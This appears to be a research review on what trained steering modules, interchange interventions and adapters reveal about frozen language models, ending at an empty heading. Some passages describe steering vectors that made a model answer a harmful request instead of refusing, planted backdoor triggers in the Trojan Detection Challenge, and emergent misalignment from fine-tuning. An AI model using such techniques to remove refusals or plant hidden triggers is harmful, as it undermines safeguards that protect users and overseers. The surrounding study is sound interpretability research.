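# What a trained steering module reveals about the model it steers

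## Trained interventions and the models they act on

A trained intervention, or intervention module, is a small component that researchers attach to a finished neural network, called the host, and train to change the host's output while the host's own weights stay fixed. Many people build these modules because adjusting a few thousand numbers takes far less computation than retraining a model with billions. Others use them to study how the host works. If one learned direction inside a language model is enough to change its answer about a city's country from "France" to "Japan", researchers may conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the model stores a city's country along that direction. Much recent work in interpretability, the study of how networks arrive at their outputs, rests on conclusions of this kind.

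### What a transformer computes

The host is usually a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each token position, a layer reads the vector, draws in information from earlier positions through a mechanism called attention, and adds its result to the vector. The vector at each position is therefore a running total of the initial vector and every layer's result so far, which researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely it is to come next.

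A state is the vector at one layer and one token position. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, and each state has 4,096 numbers. The site of an intervention is the layer and token position, or set of such positions, where the module changes the state. Every later layer then works from the changed state as if the host had produced it.

### Training a module through a frozen host

Freezing a host means keeping its weights fixed during training. The researcher runs the host with the module in place and computes a loss, a number that measures how far the output is from a target. Gradient descent then calculates which small change to each trainable number in the module would lower the loss, and makes those changes. This calculation runs backwards through every host layer above the site, so the host's frozen weights affect every update to the module.

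One formula covers most modules:

h′ = h + g(h, c)

Here h is the state the host computed, g is what the module adds, and c is any other input to the module. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) gives a much more general mathematical treatment that covers copying states, learning subspaces and steering. For this report, the main concern is what g can depend on, because a module with more inputs can do more of the computation itself.

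In a **steering vector**, g is constant. The module adds the same vector v, scaled by a strength α, for every input, giving h + αv. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) trains a typical steering vector, starting from zero and using 50 question-and-answer pairs, until the host shows a chosen trait, such as answering "cat". The paper adds the vector at every token position in all but the first two and last two layers, and caps the vector's length.

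A **subspace interchange** takes c from a second run of the same host. Call the state from that run s. The module adds PPᵀ(s − h), where the columns of P are k perpendicular directions of length one. Multiplying by Pᵀ reads off how far s and h differ along those directions, and multiplying by P turns the answer back into a full-sized vector. The result agrees with s inside the subspace and with h everywhere else. Training chooses only which part to copy, and the copied values are ones the host computed on a real input. (The combination of copied and uncopied parts may still be new to it.)

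**Representation fine-tuning** does not use a second run. *ReFT* (2024) takes the interchange formula and replaces the copied values with a learned linear function of h, so the module adds Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh), where R plays the role of Pᵀ. The module can therefore set the subspace to values that the host never produces on any input.

An **adapter** is a small set of trained parameters added to the frozen host, often as a change to its weights. The best-known design is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), introduced by Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) in *LoRA*. Where the host multiplies an input x by a weight matrix W₀, the adapted host computes W₀x + BAx, where A and B are thin matrices whose product has a low rank. B starts at zero, so the adapter initially changes nothing. In the formula above, g is the difference that BA makes to what the layer writes into the residual stream. Since Hu and colleagues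 placed their adapters on attention weights, that difference also depends on states at other token positions. On GPT-3, a rank of one or two was enough, compared with a full rank of 12,288. A rank-four adapter for GPT-3 takes up 35 megabytes, which is a ten-thousandth of the host's size but still many millions of numbers.

A **hypernetwork** is a separate network that produces the intervention. In *HYPERSTEER*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) trained one that takes an instruction, such as a request for C++ syntax, along with the host's states on the user's prompt, and outputs a vector to add. The design simplifies HyperDAS, an earlier hypernetwork for learning interchanges. They built the hypernetwork from a trainable copy of the host with some later layers removed, so unlike a fixed vector, it can do its own computation, using much of the host's machinery.

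### Distributed alignment search

An interchange intervention runs the host on one input, the base, and replaces part of its state with the value from another input, the source. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses training to find the subspace to replace. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DAS as a test of whether a network implements a given algorithm. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applied it to facts about cities. The following example shows the steps with a base and source in the style of *RAVEL*.

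1. Write the hypothesis as a small algorithm. This one looks up the city's country, holds it in a variable, and prints the variable when the prompt asks for the country.
2. Choose a base input, "Paris is a city in the country of", and a source input, "Tokyo is a large city".
3. Work out the counterfactual label. If the algorithm ran on the base but took its country variable from the source, it would print "Japan".
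4. Choose a site and a subspace size k. Huang and colleagues used the last token of the city's name, one layer at a time.
5. Run the host on the source and record the state s. Run it on the base as far as the site, replace h with h + PPᵀ(s − h), and let the remaining layers finish.
6. Compute the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the host gives "Japan" a high probability.
7. Update P by gradient descent, keeping its columns perpendicular and of length one. The host and the algorithm both stay frozen. Repeat over many pairs.

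Geiger and colleagues use a toy network to show why one would learn a subspace rather than just swap neurons (the individual numbers in a state). The network computes the logical AND of two bits. Its weights rotate the pair of bits by 20 degrees, add the two resulting numbers and subtract 1.8; a total above zero means "true". With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, an algorithm that holds each bit in its own variable returns "true" when its first variable is copied from the source, because both bits are then 1. Copying the network's first neuron instead gives a total of −0.26, or "false", because each neuron holds a mixture of both bits. Undoing the rotation, copying the first coordinate and rotating again gives 0.08, or "true", which matches the algorithm. The right rotation can be read off this network's weights, but nobody knows it in advance for a language model, so DAS has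 to search for it.

The score for the search is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the host gives the output the algorithm predicts. In one experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. For an algorithm that computes the equality of each pair separately, DAS reached an IIA of 100% in the network's first layer, while a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 60%. In the third layer, DAS scored about 50%, no better than guessing.

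A trained intervention can still score poorly on a large model. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports an attempt to move the carry between four-digit arithmetic problems. The learned subspaces took up about half of the 4,096 dimensions. On 64 held-out pairs, they produced the exact counterfactual answer once (1.6%) in one version of the host model and eight times (12.5%) in another.

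The meaning of a high IIA depends on which pairs are tested. If every pair calls for a change, a subspace that copies everything about Tokyo into the Paris prompt will score well. Researchers therefore add pairs where the answer should stay the same. *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (2024), for instance, uses 1,600 interchanges that target a city's country and 1,600 that target its continent, and a country interchange must leave the continent unchanged. The basic DAS loss does not include this requirement. Huang and colleagues found that the subspaces it learned for other city attributes tended to change continent and time zone as well. When they added a term that penalised side effects, the combined score for changing the target and preserving other attributes rose from 57.3% to 65.6% on unseen prompts.

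### Interventions that involve no training

Whole-state patching copies the entire state at a site from the source run into the base run. It involves no choice of subspace and no training loss, so it transfers only what the host computed at the site. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) uses it as the reference for learned interventions for this reason.

Whole-state patching can look poor or excellent next to DAS on a benchmark, depending on the question. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on the variable for a city's country. Averaged over layers, DAS had an IIA of 57% on Gemma 2 and 58% on Llama 3.1, against 49% and 47% for copying the whole state. But only half of the test prompts ask about the country. A patch that carries everything over will mostly pass on that half and fail on the rest, while a patch that does nothing will do the reverse,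 so both score near 50%. Whole-state patching scores lower because it also changes everything else in the state, so its score is not evidence that the state lacks the country. On multiple-choice science questions, where the variable to move was the answer itself, copying the whole state reached 100% at the best layer in both models, compared with 94% and 99% for DAS.

Steering vectors can also be computed without training. The usual method, difference of class means, is described in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025). It averages the host's states on inputs that show a concept, then subtracts the average of its states on inputs that do not. This takes only forward runs and arithmetic. The method never checks what adding the vector does to the output, so the result describes how the host's states differ between two sets of text, whether or not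 it steers the model. *SALSA* (2026) instead trains vectors by optimising them directly on the task, using a frozen model that takes speech as input.

Trained vectors steer much better than difference-of-means vectors. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) scores steered responses from 0 to 2 on whether they express a concept, follow the user's instruction and read fluently. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the published results. Difference-of-means vectors scored 0.297 on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 0.322 on the 9-billion-parameter version. Trained vectors scored 0.663 and 0.788 at the same layers.

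Two details in Bao and colleagues weaken the case that this gap shows training finding the host's true direction for a concept where averaging misses it. First, vectors trained with the strength α fixed at 1 scored 0.072 and 0.024, far below the untrained ones. Varying α during training accounts for most of the recovery from those scores, so the score depends heavily on the training recipe as well as on the host. Second, the vectors were trained to make the host more likely to produce responses written by a different model, GPT-4o mini, which had been asked to include the concept.

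DAS has a more principled target, since its labels come from an explicit hypothesis about the host. But the loss in step 6 depends only on the probability of "Japan". It has no term for how the host gets from Paris to France without intervention, so any P that produces the right word will satisfy it. It is therefore unclear what the module's solution reveals about the host.

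## From a successful intervention to a claim about the model

Researchers often take a working intervention as evidence about how the host behaves without it. In particular, they cite steering as support for the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents a concept as a direction in its states, and the concept's intensity as the distance along that direction. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) say the weak version, that this holds for some concepts, is "supported by the successes of linear probes", activation steering and sparse autoencoders. A probe is a classifier that predicts a property from the states, and a sparse autoencoder is a network that splits states into a large set of candidate features. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, lists the same three kinds of evidence.

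Successful steering is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it seems. If adding a vector changes the output as expected, that shows that the later layers respond to that direction, but not that the earlier layers ever use it to represent the concept. Sharkey and colleagues want researchers to test such interpretations before accepting them, and regret how often the field has mistaken hypotheses for conclusions.

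*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) used probes to find a three-dimensional subspace for the positions of objects, then pushed the model's states along it just before the model answered. The model gave the intended spatial relation 74.3% of the time, and the paper concludes that the representation "is used by the model in generation". The probes show that the positions are readable and the steering shows that the subspace can change the answer, but neither result shows that the model relies on the subspace when nobody is steering it.

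In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common such gaps are by comparing 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. They judged that about half of the claims can be read as stronger than the methods support. They call these gaps "potential" because a verb such as "encodes" may just be the field's usual wording.

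### Five claims

One can base at least five claims on the observation that a module works. Suppose a module at one site makes the host answer "Japan" where it would have answered "France".

1. Reachability: some change at this site makes the host give this output.
2. Information: the states that the host computes there on ordinary inputs carry the property, in this case the city's country.
3. Natural use: the host relies on that information, at that site, when it answers ordinary inputs.
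4. Unique representation: the direction that the module found is the host's representation of the country, and not one of several that would work.
5. Prior ability: the host could already do the task, and the module only brought the ability out.

The list runs roughly from weakest to strongest, but a later claim does not always imply the earlier ones. A host may have an ability without any single direction for it. A state may also carry information of little use for steering. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), the direction that best separated the model's states scored 0.156 for steering, compared with 0.530 for an average of four probe directions.

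Reachability is the claim that a suitable change exists. A successful module proves this, at least for the inputs tested, by making such a change. Its success alone does not prove any of the other four claims.

Successful steering does not show that the part of the state it changes carries information. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues point out that steering can act on a part that has the same value for every input. Suppose one number in the state is always 0, and the later layers would turn a 5 there into "Japan". A vector that adds 5 works every time, although the number carries no information about any city. An interchange intervention would reveal this, because it would only replace a 0 with another 0.

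An interchange writes only values copied from the host, so if the output follows the source city across many new pairs, the source states must carry the country, or something that correlates with it in the test data. A steering vector or an adapter with the same success rate would not support this conclusion, because neither is restricted to copied values.

Showing that the host's states contain information is not enough to establish natural use. *Representation Without Control* (2026) notes that readable representations "may be epiphenomenal", meaning that they are present in the states without affecting the output. Even when a direction is readable and effective for steering, the host may ordinarily get its answers another way, such as from a second copy of the country at a later token. A successful edit also does not show that the edited component is necessary for the behaviour or the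 best place to edit, as *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) observes. Editing other components may work equally well, which also weakens the claim of unique representation.

### The four missing premises

The usual conclusion is that the host represents the property along this direction, uses it, and could do the task all along. Getting there from a module's success takes four more premises:

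1. No quite different perturbation would do as well.
2. The module did not supply the computation.
3. The effect travels by routes that the host normally uses.
4. The size of the effect measures the host and not the training objective.

The claim of unique representation depends on the first premise, which is doubtful for steering vectors at least. In *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024) found that when they trained steering vectors several times on GPT2-XL, the vectors converged to different directions every time. The claim of prior ability depends on the second premise, because a module with enough capacity may do the task itself. The claim of natural use depends on the third, because an intervention can act through connections that are inactive on ordinary inputs. The claim about information also depends on the third premise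 when a steering vector's success is the only evidence for it.

The fourth premise matters whenever someone argues from a number. If steering succeeds 90% of the time at layer 20 and 40% at layer 10, a different loss or a longer vector might change both figures and even their order, so the figures alone don't show that the concept is mostly at layer 20.

Joshi and colleagues use the term "control handle" for what a steering experiment finds. Before anyone treats it as a variable in the host's own computation, they want evidence that it keeps working on other kinds of input, that it is specific to a limited subspace, and ideally that interventions on it combine properly with the host's other computations. These are good tests of the first and third premises but weaker tests of the second, because a module that has learned to do the task itself may also keep working on other kinds of input.

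### A vector that changes the language

Suppose a vector makes a model answer in French. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) ran similar experiments with English, Chinese and Spanish, using vectors computed without training. For each layer, the method collects the states at the last token of each sentence in thousands of translated pairs, uses principal component analysis to find the directions along which those states vary most, and keeps the direction that best separates the two languages.

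Chinese output is clearly reachable by steering Qwen 3.5-2B. Adding the English-to-Chinese vector at layer 18 of 24 made 99.4% of the generated characters Chinese. A random vector of the same length gave 2.7%, so the effect depends on the vector's direction, not just its length.

The claim about information also holds, because Srivastav found the direction in a way that ensures the host's states on English and Chinese sentences already separate along it before any steering. Training a vector only to produce French would not guarantee this, so one would have to check separately whether the host's states on ordinary French and English text differ along that vector.

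The evidence on whether the model uses the language direction without steering is mixed. Srivastav took prompts on which the model normally wrote 89.0% Chinese characters, and set the state's position along the language direction to the average over both languages. This barely changed the output in the early and middle layers, but at the last layer it reduced the share of Chinese to 17.6%. Steering towards English also worked in the middle layers, so successful steering at a layer did not reliably show that the model depended on the direction there. However, the weak effect of averaging in the early and middle layers does not rule out that the model uses the direction there, because later layers may restore the missing value or read the language from other directions.

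Srivastav regards the direction as one useful part of a broader representation of language, and does not claim that it is unique. A difference-of-means vector, matched for the size of the change, also produced Chinese, but less often (11.2% of the time, compared with 24.5% for the direction).

Prior ability is the last claim on the list, yet here it is the easiest to establish. Without steering, the model got 92.0% of 200 science questions right. With moderate steering, it reasoned in Chinese on 98.0% of them and still got 80.5% right. The vector was the same for all 200 questions, so it could not contain the answers, or the Chinese sentences that led to them. Whatever varied from one question to the next came from the host. There is also a simpler test, which is to ask: a prompt alone got the model to reason in Chinese on 70.5% of the questions. (Strong steering produced Chinese every time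 and not one valid answer, so a high language score can hide a broken model.)

### A lookup table before the output

A module could store a table of 10,000 questions and their answers. It would look up the question and write the answer into the readout, the last state before the host computes its output.

This always works. The host's score for token j is uⱼ·h, where h is the readout and uⱼ is the token's row of the output matrix. (Most transformers rescale the readout first, which complicates the formula but not the argument.) To make the host output token a, the module needs a direction w that raises a's score more than any other token's. Any readout on which the host would rank a first is such a direction. The module adds βw, and a wins once

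β(uₐ − uⱼ)·w > (uⱼ − uₐ)·h for every other token j.

The right-hand side is token j's lead over a before the intervention. The left-hand side grows without limit as β increases, so a large enough β overrides anything the host computed. If the host preferred a wrong answer by 9 points and each unit of w closes the gap by one point, β = 10 is enough.

The module scores 100% on its 10,000 questions. Reachability holds, but it would also hold for a host with the same output matrix and random numbers in all its layers. The score is therefore no evidence of whether the host's states carry the answers, whether it uses them, or whether it could have answered a single question on its own. The second premise fails because every answer came from the module. The third premise is not the problem, since the effect passes through the output matrix, which the host uses on every input.

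Success on held-out inputs rules out the table of memorised answers, which has no entries for new questions, but it does not rule out a module that has learned the task itself. A small calculator in the same place could multiply any two numbers and write the product into the readout, so it would pass a test on new problems even if the host could not multiply.

Even with identical success rates, the language vector and the lookup table would support different conclusions about the model's prior ability, because the vector adds the same thing whatever the question, while the table adds a different answer for each one. Many trained modules fall between the two, so their success rates are hard to interpret without knowing what the modules could have done alone.

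### What a failed module shows

Stoehr and colleagues argue that an effective intervention may be necessary, but is not sufficient, for believing that a behaviour has a particular location in the model. If so, failure should count against the location only when no possible change there works. A training run tries only some of the possible changes, and it may miss one that works because it had too little data, a bad learning rate or too small a subspace.

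Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, give an example of how a failed intervention can mislead. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, 32 per layer. They started with an existing heuristic that uses probes to pick the 16 heads whose states best distinguish true answers from false ones, then adds the average difference between those states to each head's output. This made the model more truthful. Making the same kind of edit at 16 randomly chosen heads often had no noticeable effect. The gap was highly significant (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and one could easily have concluded that the random heads had nothing to do with truthfulness.

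Wang and Veitch then trained the edits, using a loss that favours true answers over false ones. At the very same random heads, trained edits were often as effective as trained edits at the selected heads, and about as effective as training across all the heads at once. The earlier failure reflected a weak way of finding edits. (The new success also undermines the idea that truthfulness is located in the selected heads.)

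A failed search is evidence that an effect is absent only if the same optimiser, with the same kind of module and a similar budget, is known to find such effects where they exist. The small equality network described earlier nearly meets this condition. Distributed alignment search succeeded in its first layer, so the chance-level score in its third layer is unlikely to come from a search that never works. The failed attempt to move the carry between arithmetic problems is harder to interpret, because the host may have no separate carry variable or the search may have missed it. To distinguish these possibilities, a researcher could train a similar host to hold a carry at a known site and check whether the same search finds it, although a planted variable may be easier to find than a natural one.

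Even a well-controlled failure is evidence only against reachability for one kind of module at one site. The states there may still carry the information, and the host may use it. For example, if later layers read the country from two token positions, changing one copy may not change the answer. The host may also be able to do the task through other sites.

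## Many different perturbations can have the same effect

If many different perturbations would have worked as well as the one the module found, the representation is not unique. It is then non-identifiable, meaning that several answers fit the observations equally well. Training returned one of them for reasons that may have little to do with the steered model.

### Directions that leave the output unchanged

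Suppose a module adds αv to the state at one site. If the addition is small, its effect on the logits is approximately

change in logits ≈ αJv

J, the Jacobian, is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each number in the state. Each entry is the rate at which one logit changes as one number in the state changes. The null space of J is the set of vectors v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0. Adding any multiple of such a vector to v makes no difference, because

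αJ(v + βv₀) = αJv + αβJv₀ = αJv.

A toy host has three numbers in its state, two tokens in its vocabulary, and a matrix J with rows (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The steering vector v = (1, 0, 0) raises the first logit by 2 and leaves the second unchanged. The vector v₀ = (1, 2, −2) changes neither logit, since 2·1 + 1·(−2) = 0 and 1·2 + 1·(−2) = 0. Every vector v + βv₀ therefore has the same effect as v. The table compares a few of these vectors with v by cosine, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

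| β | v + βv₀ | Change in logits | Length | Cosine with v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | (2, 2, −2) | (2, 0) | 3.46 | 0.58 |
| −1 | (0, −2, 2) | (2, 0) | 2.83 | 0.00 |
| −2 | (−1, −4, 4) | (2, 0) | 5.74 | −0.17 |

Both v and (0, −2, 2) work perfectly, but a researcher who found v would say that the concept is in the first number of the state, while one who found (0, −2, 2) would say that it is in the second and third numbers and that the first is irrelevant.

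The toy host has a null space because J has more columns than rows. In a language model, J is much taller than it is wide. For Llama 3.1 8B, it has about 128,000 rows, one for each token in the vocabulary, and 4,096 columns, one for each number in the state. A matrix of that shape usually has no null space apart from the zero vector, but it may have an approximate one, made up of directions that change the logits only slightly. β then has a limit, because a large enough multiple of v₀ would have a noticeable effect. If one unit of v₀ moves the logits by 0.01 and nobody would notice a change below 0.5, β can be at most about 50. J also varies from prompt to prompt, so v₀ must have little effect on the logits for all of them.

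Different steering vectors can have the same measured effect even when the host's Jacobian has no null space, because researchers rarely compare whole sets of logits. They usually check one number per prompt, such as a classifier's score for formality or the log-probability of "Japan". To first order, a vector affects that number only through its component along the number's gradient. A hundred test prompts supply at most a hundred gradients, so in a state with 4,096 numbers, the steering vector can move in at least 3,996 dimensions without changing any of the hundred scores to first order.

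### A test on two language models

In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) state the null-space argument as a formal proposition and test its consequences on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For each of five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness), they wrote 50 pairs of prompts, one high in the trait and one low, and took the average difference between the states at the middle layer as v. They then steered with v alone and with v plus a random perpendicular vector of length one, and had classifiers score the outputs on 100 new prompts.

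The two sets of scores hardly differed. Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) averaged 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen over ten random vectors. Venkatesh and Kurapath consider anything below 0.2 negligible. With 100 prompts per condition, two identical treatments would differ by about 0.11 on average by chance if the outputs are independent, so the added vector may well have had no effect.

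It is less clear that this supports non-identifiability. The sum of v and a perpendicular vector still contains all of v, so the result shows that a little noise doesn't change v's effect much, which would be true even if v were the only direction that mattered. The paper also doesn't give the length of v, so we can't tell how large the noise is relative to it. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns v by less than 6 degrees if v has length 10, but by 45 degrees if v has length 1, which would make the result more interesting.

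The paper also omits a more basic measurement, the effect size for v against no steering. Its plots include the unsteered scores (α = 0), but its effect sizes all compare one steered condition with another. If v barely changed a trait, then v plus almost any small perturbation would barely change it too, and the two would look equivalent.

This matters most for what should be the most informative experiment, in which Venkatesh and Kurapath compared v with a second vector for each trait, the direction along which the states vary most. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, so the vectors were different, but |d| stayed below 0.27 throughout. In the most extreme case, sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed in partly opposite directions, yet the scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. If steering is roughly linear, the part of the second vector that opposes v should have lowered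 the sentiment that v raises, so the rest of it would have had to more than offset that to produce similar scores. A simpler explanation is that neither vector changed sentiment much.

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compared the same two kinds of vector where steering clearly worked, and the vectors had very different effects. On seven two-option tests of behaviours such as refusal and corrigibility, a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model chose the target behaviour 75% of the time on average with the mean-difference vector added and 18% with it subtracted. Using the direction of greatest variation instead moved that average only between 53% and 45%.

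Venkatesh and Kurapath also measured changes in the logits, this time using a perpendicular vector as long as v. If that vector lay mostly in the null space, adding it should have changed the logits little. It moved them 85% to 105% as much as v did in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as much in Llama. They emphasise instead that adding the perpendicular vector to v changed the logits less than replacing v with a random vector of the same length, with ratios between 0.47 and 0.73. But the ratio should be about 0.71 even without a null space, if all directions matter equally, because replacing a vector with an unrelated one of equal length shifts the state √2 times as far as adding one. Qwen's five ratios run from 0.67 to 0.73. Llama's are lower, which fits with v moving its logits more than a random direction does.

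Their estimate that the null space takes up 86% to 94% of the state has problems too. They based it on the host's states on 200 prompts, which varied mostly within about 60 dimensions for Llama and 116 to 139 for Qwen. If each prompt contributes one state, 200 of them can vary in at most 199 dimensions, so at least 95% of Llama's 4,096 would look empty for any host. (By the paper's formula, 57 dimensions out of 4,096 would leave 98.6% empty, not the 94.3% it reports.) The estimate also measures only where the host's states vary, and Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether the directions with little variation are the ones later layers ignore.

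A few results go against equivalence. With 50 random perpendicular directions per trait, the average |d| was above the 0.2 threshold in three of the ten combinations of trait and model. In a test across different kinds of prompt, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. The paper attributes this to the higher variance of those classifiers, but d has the standard deviation in its denominator, so more variance should make d smaller.

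The proposition holds under its stated conditions because it follows from linear algebra. The experiments add little to it. Searches that produced quite different solutions, each shown to work, provide better evidence.

### Searches that end in different places

An informal 2024 experiment tested how many different vectors could have the same effect on Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, whose states have 2,048 dimensions. It started with a vector of length 7 that, when added at layer 8, made the model answer a harmful request with Python code. It then used gradient descent to search for a perpendicular vector that would lead to the same average state at layer 16, then for another perpendicular to both, and so on. Roughly the first 800 of these mutually perpendicular vectors still made the model write code.

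The new vectors were much longer than the original, at around 20. When scaled back to length 7, some of them had no effect, and the model refused the request as usual. This resembles the toy host, where the alternatives to v were all longer because they included a large component that had no effect.

Perhaps all 800 vectors worked because each had a small component along one effective direction. The squares of the cosines between one direction and a set of mutually perpendicular vectors cannot add up to more than 1, so 800 vectors of length 20 could each have a component of about 20/√800 ≈ 0.7 along the effective direction. If a component of 0.7 were enough to produce code, the original vector would have worked at a tenth of its length.

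However, that explanation wrongly predicts that the average of the first 20 vectors would produce code. Averaging keeps whatever the vectors share, so the average should still have contained 0.7 units. Instead, the model refused, and wrote code only when the average was scaled back up. The later layers evidently respond to these vectors nonlinearly, which the null-space argument does not cover. The search also required a match at layer 16, so vectors that differed at layer 8 had to converge by layer 16. Studying layer 16 instead might have revealed a much smaller range of solutions.

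Separate training runs can produce different vectors even when nothing forces them apart. Stoehr and colleagues' vectors for GPT2-XL, mentioned earlier, differed in every run. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found the same in Gemma 3 12B, a more recent and much larger model. They gave a numerical function a meaningless codename and used examples of the function's inputs and outputs to train a vector that was added at the codename. The steered model could then describe the function, although the training examples never did. When they repeated the training five times for the same function, the vectors had low cosine similarities with one another.

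Wang and colleagues also computed a vector without training, by taking the host's average state on the function's real name, such as "divide_by_four", and subtracting its state on the codename. In early layers this vector also worked well, but the trained vectors were consistently far from it. This makes it harder to interpret a trained vector as the host's representation, because the vector computed from the host's own states is a natural candidate for that representation.

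Similar behaviour in new settings does not require a shared direction either. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares vectors meant to make a model's written reasoning more faithful to how it reached its answer. A vector trained on one set of questions, BBH, also worked on another, MMLU, although it aligned with none of the vectors from the other datasets. However, it acted at layer 3, much earlier than they did, and directions at distant layers may not be comparable. In Qwen 3.5 9B, the vectors had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 with one another, while two random directions in states of this size typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. Those vectors clearly had something in common, but they had no effect on behaviour.

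Nobody knows the right answer in any of these cases, but it is known when triggers are planted. A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger phrase. NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)*, the official page of the Trojan Detection Challenge, describes a competition in which the organisers trained thousands of trojans into a language model and asked entrants to find the triggers. Entrants change the input text rather than a state, but they face the same problem of inference, because a phrase that produces the target output may not be the trigger that the model learned.

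Competition entrants searching for triggers planted in a language model usually found other phrases instead. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the attack success rate, which measures how often a submitted trigger produces the target output, from recall, which measures how well the submissions recover the planted triggers. Entrants found it much easier to get a high success rate than a high recall. The best recall scores were around 0.16, roughly what a simple baseline achieved. The model did respond to the planted triggers, but it also responded to many other phrases, so a search that rewards only the output does not favor the planted ones.

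### Searches that end in the same place

Other experiments find that different perturbations have very similar effects. Much of this evidence comes from work on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) examined three versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with adapters trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. The three shared a direction in their states with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for an empirical baseline.

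Nadaf also located a related subspace in the original model, before any of this training. The method has the model read the same response after two different system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as cautious, and compares the model's states. Adding the resulting directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time, while a random vector of the same length had no such effect.

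Does this agreement mean that the direction is the only one that works? Not by itself, because gradient descent can make runs agree even when countless other solutions exist. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, the gradient with respect to v is αJᵀg. Its component along any null-space vector v₀ is proportional to

v₀ · Jᵀg = (Jv₀) · g = 0.

To first order, then, plain gradient descent never moves v along the null space, so a steering vector that starts at zero never gains a null-space component. In the toy host, it ends at (0.89, −0.22, 0.22), the shortest vector that changes the logits by (2, 0). Repeated runs from zero would agree perfectly, although every vector in the table would work equally well. Runs from different random vectors would disagree, because each would keep the null-space component of its starting point.

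The agreement among Nadaf's three adapters is more impressive because they learned from different data. They did share a host model and a training method, so this direction may be the easiest route to misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. One can test whether it is the only route by blocking it and checking whether training still produces misalignment. When Nadaf removed the subspace from the model's states throughout fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing a random subspace of the same size made no difference.

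This is the best evidence for uniqueness in any of these studies, but blocking the subspace also abolished the narrow behaviour that the training data taught. The model may therefore have failed to learn anything from the data, rather than failed only to reach misalignment by another route. When Nadaf applied the same projection to the weight gradients, misalignment stayed at 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without it, presumably because training produced other weight changes that led to similar states. The solution may be nearly unique as a direction in the states, even if many different weight changes could produce it.

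In *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, an October 2026 study of adapters, the weight updates from two random seeds had a cosine of 0.026, but their effects on the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.934. Each update is a product BA, so its rows are combinations of the rows of A. Because A starts out random and changes little during training, updates from different seeds are nearly perpendicular whatever they compute. Someone who compared only the weights would wrongly conclude that the adapters had learned different things.

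The choice of baseline can also mislead in the other direction, by making agreement look more meaningful than it is. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) reports that when SmolLM2-360M was fine-tuned on the same data with different seeds, the update directions overlapped by 0.34 to 0.51. That looks very large next to the 0.02 overlap between the updates and random subspaces. But runs on different data overlapped by 0.12 to 0.13, apparently because fine-tuning tends to use certain directions for almost anything. Agreement between two trained modules is informative only to the extent that it exceeds the agreement between modules trained for unrelated purposes.

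Vectors computed by averaging are more stable still. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) tested 36 datasets, and on most of them a mean-difference vector from 100 samples had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the vector from 500 samples. That is useful to know before steering with such a vector, but it isn't evidence that the vector is unique. An average converges as the sample grows, and it would do so even if many other vectors had the same effect on the output.

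### Preferring short or sparse solutions

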